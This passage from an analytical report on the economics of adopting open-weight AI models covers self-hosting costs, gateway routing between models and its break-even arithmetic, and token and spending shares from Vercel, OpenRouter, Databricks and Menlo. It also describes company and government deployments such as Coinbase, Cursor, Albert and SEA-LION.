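The owner of a server also benefits as open-weight models improve, because the same server can run the newer ones. A shortage of memory chips makes a new server more expensive but also raises the resale value of an old one. A bank that owns its chips avoids increases in the price of a paid service. In August, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price, which Mozilla calls the first such rise for an open-weight model. Still, committing to one server for five years is risky, and an organisation that is unsure of its volume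 should rent first.

Staff costs are less likely to fall. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, the most common answer, and 24% named maintenance. Falconer advises most enterprises to use a hosting company unless AI is central to their business and they have the scale and expertise to run the models themselves (*Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, 2026). Falconer works for the data-software company Confluent, but the bank's figures support the advice.

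### When control is worth the extra cost

At one-tenth utilisation, the bank would spend $20,000 a month on work that would cost about $1,600 on Bedrock with the same model. Controlling the machines would therefore cost an extra $220,000 or so a year, and a bank that already trusts Amazon with its customers' accounts gets little for that money.

A defence ministry can't send classified files to an ordinary paid service, so for those files it should compare the cost of self-hosting with that of an air-gapped proprietary model or of having people do the work. The extra cost can also be worth paying for urgent work such as fraud review. The bank should compare the $220,000 with the cost of the fraud it would miss during an interruption like the one in June.

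Self-hosting costs much less when a small model is good enough. At GMI Cloud's price, one H200 costs about $1,900 a month, and imec found that one H200 could easily serve 32 simultaneous sessions with Qwen3.6. That model solved barely a third of imec's programming tasks, but sorting letters is easier. An organisation can also fine-tune a small model for one job, as Bridgewater did with a larger Qwen. The agency should therefore test the smallest plausible model first and buy a bigger server only if that model fails.

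## Dividing work between models, and what organisations have done so far

A small model on an agency's own server may be good at sorting letters and bad at drafting legal opinions. The agency can instead send each request to the cheapest model that is good enough for the work and allowed to see the data. Engineers call this routing. Dhruv Amin, who co-founded the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that companies are "chartering a jet to cross the street" when they use frontier models for everything.

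### How a gateway chooses a model

Routing usually runs through a gateway, a program that sits between an organisation's software and the models it uses. The gateway holds the account keys for every provider, so employees don't need their own. Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway* describes a commercial version that controls which AI services each team can use, directs traffic, applies policies and monitors use.

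Suppose a bank's complaints system sends a request for a summary. The gateway first checks which employee and which application sent it. It then reads the label on the data and rules out every destination not approved for that kind of data. It picks the cheapest remaining one that has passed the bank's own test for summaries. If the reply fails a check, perhaps because the account number is missing, the gateway tries the next model on the list or passes the job to a person.

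The bank's rules might look like this.

| Work | Where the data may go | First choice | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts for the public website | Any approved provider | A cheap hosted open-weight model | A frontier model |
| Programming | Providers approved for the bank's code | Ergo on Bedrock | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Complaint summaries | The bank's own servers | A small downloaded model | A larger model on the same servers, then staff |
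| Plans for a merger | The bank's own servers, or one provider with a negotiated contract | The strongest model available there | Lawyers and bankers |

The rules have to name the host as well as the model, because the host is the company that sees the prompts.

The gateway should consider a request's sensitivity before its difficulty, because the bank can repeat a job that went to too weak a model but can't recall a prompt that went to the wrong company. For the same reason, sensitivity labels should come from the system that holds the data. A complaints system, for example, can mark everything it sends as confidential. If the gateway has to guess from the text, and it catches 98% of the 2,000 requests a month that contain customers' details, it will still misroute 40. Automatic fallback needs the same care, since a gateway that switches to an outside provider whenever the bank's server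 is busy will leak data.

Difficulty is harder to judge in advance. A short question such as "Is this clause enforceable?" could take a lawyer a day. The simplest method is to sort requests by type of task and test the models on each type. Another is to send requests to the cheaper model first and check its answers, which works well if the check is reliable. Changing models halfway through a long agent session is expensive, because the new model has to process the whole conversation without the discount for cached text.

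A gateway also makes suppliers easier to replace, because the bank can change where prompts are sent in one place instead of in every application. High-volume workloads on the gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company, use more than 30 models on average, according to its *AI Gateway production index*. The bank still has to test each replacement and often has to rewrite its instructions. It also becomes dependent on the gateway. A rented gateway handles every prompt and can stop all the bank's AI work at once, so a bank with sensitive data should probably run its own and keep a spare.

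### What routing saves and how errors cancel the saving

Let f be the share of tokens that an organisation moves to a cheaper model, and k the cheaper model's price as a fraction of the old price. If the number of tokens stays the same,

new bill ÷ old bill = (1 − f) + f × k.

If 80% of tokens cost a tenth as much, the total bill falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the original, so a monthly bill of $10,000 becomes $2,800.

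The 80% has to be a share of tokens, not requests, because hard tasks use far more tokens than easy ones. If the bank moves 80% of its requests but they account for only half its tokens, the bill falls to 55% of its original level. If the cheap model also needs three times as many tokens for the same work, the bill falls only to 65%.

Misrouted hard tasks can cost much more than that. Suppose the $10,000 covered 10,000 tasks of equal size, and the bank saves $7,200 by moving 8,000 of them to the cheaper model. Each extra failure takes a person 15 minutes to find and repair, which costs $20 at $80 an hour. The saving is gone after 360 extra failures, or 4.5% of the tasks moved. If the extra failure rate is 10%, the bank is $8,800 worse off than if it had left everything with the expensive model.

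If software can detect the 800 failures, for example by running a program's tests, the gateway can send only those tasks to the stronger model at $1 each. The total bill is then $3,600, or 36% of the original. Routing is safer for code with good tests than for advice whose mistakes appear months later.

The bank can't correct the mistake in this way when it sends a secret to the wrong model. If one leak costs it $1 million in legal fees, customer notices and fines, that equals more than eleven years of savings at $7,200 a month.

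On hard work, the price of a model can matter much less than the cost of correcting its output. Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that, in a test by Harvey, a fine-tuned Kimi 2.6 fully passed 15 of 100 legal tasks for $84, while Claude Opus passed 14 for $954. The two models performed about equally well, but a lawyer would have to correct about 85 results from either one, which would probably cost far more than running either model.

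### Tokens and money on Vercel's gateway

Vercel publishes monthly figures from its gateway, which processes tens of trillions of tokens a month. In June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of those tokens for just under 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). For a share t of tokens and a share s of spending, the price of an open-weight token relative to any other token is

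(s ÷ t) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − t)) = (0.04 ÷ 0.29) ÷ (0.96 ÷ 0.71) ≈ 0.10.

Customers therefore paid about a tenth as much for an open-weight token, the same ratio as in the bank's example. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so large customers with discounts may see a different ratio.

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share rose to 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July. The average price of an open-weight token rose to about a sixth of that of a proprietary token, because customers were using more of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts the open-weight share for August at 56% of tokens and 14% of spending. The average price of a token on the gateway fell another 23.2% that month, according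 to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

July's figures are good evidence that companies route work between models. Vercel calculates that the average price would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Among the thousands of teams that used more than ten million tokens in both months, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter, typically teams that had paid very little before, paid at least 20% more.

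Proprietary models also processed about 43% more tokens in July than in June. Total volume on the gateway rose 59%, so open-weight volume nearly doubled as its share rose from 29% to 36%.

Vercel's figures count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, four Chinese labs that serve their own models on the gateway. They leave out open-weight models from other hosts, so the true open-weight share is higher. Judging by these figures, most of this growth seems to have come from customers who rented open-weight models from the developers, which gave them a low price but not the extra control of running the models themselves.

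Much of the shift was in consumer products, such as personal assistants, where a poor answer usually does little harm. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

### What other data shows and leaves out

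The shift to open-weight models has gone even further on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts the open-weight share at 69.1% of tokens. However, agents generate about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, and one long programming job can use more tokens than thousands of short questions.

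Corporate customers started later. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open-weight models rose from 7.3% of enterprise tokens at Databricks in July to 30.9% in November. In July, the share on Vercel was about five times as high as at Databricks. The figures can differ because Databricks sells data systems to large companies, while many of Vercel's customers build websites and apps.

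Data from the payments company Ramp show that 6.1% of its American business customers that buy AI paid for a platform serving open-weight models in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). That figure might miss companies that pay for Ergo through their ordinary Amazon bill.

*2025*, a report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 88% of enterprises' API spending, with shares of 40%, 27% and 21% respectively. Sceptics can point to the 88% because the report calls it "usage", but a cheap model can do a lot of work and hardly affect a share of spending. Menlo asked 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 how they divided their work between models, weighted the answers by each company's scale and compared them with published revenue.

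The next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), reports that the three labs' combined share of API spending had reached 95%. Open-weight models' share of usage had risen from 11% to 19%, but they accounted for only 4% of spending. These shares are consistent with Menlo's average prices, which are about 13 cents per million tokens for open-weight models and 70 cents for proprietary ones, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in both proprietary and open-weight models.

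Menlo also found that 89% of American enterprises' spending on open-weight models went to Chinese models, with 61% going to Kimi alone. A year earlier, it estimated that Chinese models made up about a tenth of enterprises' open-weight usage. Spending and usage are different measures, but that difference alone can't explain such a large change.

| Source | Whom it covers | Open-weight share | What it leaves out |
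|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan-Nichols, on Vercel | Applications on Vercel's gateway | 56% of tokens, August 2026 | Models bought elsewhere, and most outside hosts of open weights |
| Tunguz, on OpenRouter | Developers and companies on the marketplace | 69% of tokens, 2026 | Direct contracts with the labs |
| Blake, on Databricks | Databricks' enterprise customers | 31% of tokens, November 2026 | Companies on other platforms |
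| Fortune, on Ramp | American businesses that pay through Ramp | 6% of AI buyers, July 2026 | How much each business uses |
| Menlo Ventures | American enterprises | 19% of usage, 4% of spending, September 2026 | Every other country |
| Mozilla | Individual developers | 79% use open models | How much work the models do |

The largest omission from these figures is self-hosting. If Revolut's programmers use a model on the company's own servers, Vercel and OpenRouter record none of the tokens, and Menlo has no API bill to count. Banks, hospitals and armies have the strongest reasons to run models privately, so the figures could miss some of the most important users. But gateways also miss companies that buy Claude or GPT directly or through a cloud platform, as most large enterprises do, so nobody can say whether a gateway's percentage is too high or too low for large organisations as a whole.

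Mozilla's survey could in principle capture private use. Half the developers used both open and proprietary models, 29% used only open models and 21% only proprietary ones. But the survey gives a developer who tries Qwen on a laptop the same weight as one who runs a bank's fraud system. Mozilla also found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than proprietary ones, which it attributes to a lack of good tools.

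### Why cheaper models went unused

Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that proprietary models handled an average of 80% of tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, although they cost about six times as much as open-weight models. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2, but GPT-4.1 was used far more.

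To separate openness from price and quality, they fitted the equation

log(tokens) = β<sub>P</sub> log(price) + β<sub>B</sub> × benchmark scores + β<sub>O</sub> × openness + error

to each model's use in July 2025. Their estimates of β<sub>O</sub> ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e<sup>−1.0</sup> − 1 = −0.63 and e<sup>−2.1</sup> − 1 = −0.88, an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a comparable proprietary one. The equation shows a correlation and can't explain it.

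Nagle and Yue then simulated a switch to open models. For each week of that summer, they moved a proprietary model's tokens to an open model if one scored higher and cost less. This cut spending by about 70%, which would save $24.8 billion a year in a market estimated at $35.1 billion.

The $24.8 billion figure is large but uncertain. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and its users can switch models unusually easily. The benchmarks may also have missed differences that customers noticed, especially since open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones. Nagle and Yue list other good reasons to stay with proprietary models, such as the cost of rewriting prompts and the chance to hold an established provider legally responsible. They also heard bad reasons, including the mistaken belief that an open model exposes its users' data to competitors. The figure therefore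 combines the value of things the benchmarks didn't measure with the cost of customers' mistakes. Customers could also have saved some of the money by moving to newer, cheaper proprietary models.

OpenRouter's open-weight share has since risen from about 20% to 69%, so many of the obstacles were evidently temporary. Open-weight models also became much better at agentic work over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from customers becoming less suspicious of them.

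### Companies that switched and companies still deciding

Some of the best-known organisations reported to have switched to open-weight models have done less than the headlines suggest. In June 2026 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that the company was "experimenting with defaulting to open weight models" such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7. Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes him as adding that engineers should still choose the right model for each task. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* describes the experiment as a company-wide move to cheap Chinese models.

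Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half, which KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* attributes to the new models together with other steps. Coinbase is a good example of routing through an internal gateway, but it isn't evidence of self-hosting, since a gateway can just as easily send requests to a rented model.

Cursor has gone further by training Kimi K2.5 into Composer, the model it offers its own customers. It relied on Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other companies, to run the model during reinforcement learning. This mixture of private weights and rented machines is common. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers did further training on a model in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, and that 91% of those who did relied on an outside partner.

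Revolut uses a self-hosted open-weight model for coding, and Hugging Face used a copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack. In July, Axios reported only that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that the data company Snowflake was testing Chinese models, while the startup Lindy had moved to DeepSeek V4. The software company SmartBear was still comparing costs in August, according to Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC told Kulp, before most of the rise at Databricks, that clients talked about open-weight models constantly but that he did not see them in use at scale.

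Palantir and Nvidia have announced the kind of system Karp recommends. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a plan for Palantir to adapt Nvidia's Nemotron models for American agencies and run them on air-gapped hardware. The agencies would train the models on their own data and own the resulting weights. The product is for sale, but the announcement names no agency that uses it and gives no test results, so it doesn't show that the product works or that agencies want it.

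### Governments outside the United States

Switzerland has its own model, Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre trained on public machines and released in September 2025 with its training data and code. A Swiss office can download it or rent it from Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecoms company. But the model's release doesn't mean that ministries use it, and Apertus is far weaker than the leading open-weight models.

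The French government has adapted models that others trained. Its digital directorate, DINUM, built Albert, a set of tools for public servants, on open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and runs it on infrastructure under French control. Advisers at public service centres began testing it in 2024. Albert is an example of a government running open-weight models, though a trial among advisers is much easier than serving a whole civil service.

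AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, adapts open-weight models to South-East Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. Earlier versions were based on Google's and Meta's models, and in November 2025 the programme released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can keep using that version whatever Alibaba does, but the next one will depend on someone publishing a better base model.

Britain has relied more on proprietary models. In 2025 its Humphrey tools, which help civil servants with jobs such as analysing consultation responses, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Britain got stronger models without training or hosting them, but accepted the risk of losing access that comes with renting.

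### Whether customers are leaving the labs

Routine work is moving to open-weight models, but few organisations have left the leading labs. Menlo estimates that American enterprises' annual spending on running AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and that the leading labs' share of it rose from 50% to 69%. Their revenue from these customers therefore grew more than sevenfold, from about $16.5 billion to $122.7 billion. Open-weight token use grew 22.5-fold, compared with 12.1-fold for proprietary models, but from a much smaller base, so proprietary models still added about four times as many tokens.

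Developers in Mozilla's survey who had tried open models and stopped using them mostly blamed practical problems with running them. They were no more likely than current users to complain of cost or compliance.

The return of Fable 5 in July is more ambiguous. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway recovered almost exactly to its level before the government's order, which suggests that the interruption did little lasting harm to demand. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Many of the June users may only have been trying a three-day-old model, so their absence in July is weak evidence that they had moved elsewhere permanently.

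The labs have reason to worry about their largest customers. Fortune (2026), citing Ramp's data, reports that frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. The 1% of businesses that spend the most, which provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Summer holidays or a finished project could explain a one-month drop, but if those customers kept cutting for a year, the labs would lose far more revenue than they have lost to DeepSeek's cheap tokens.
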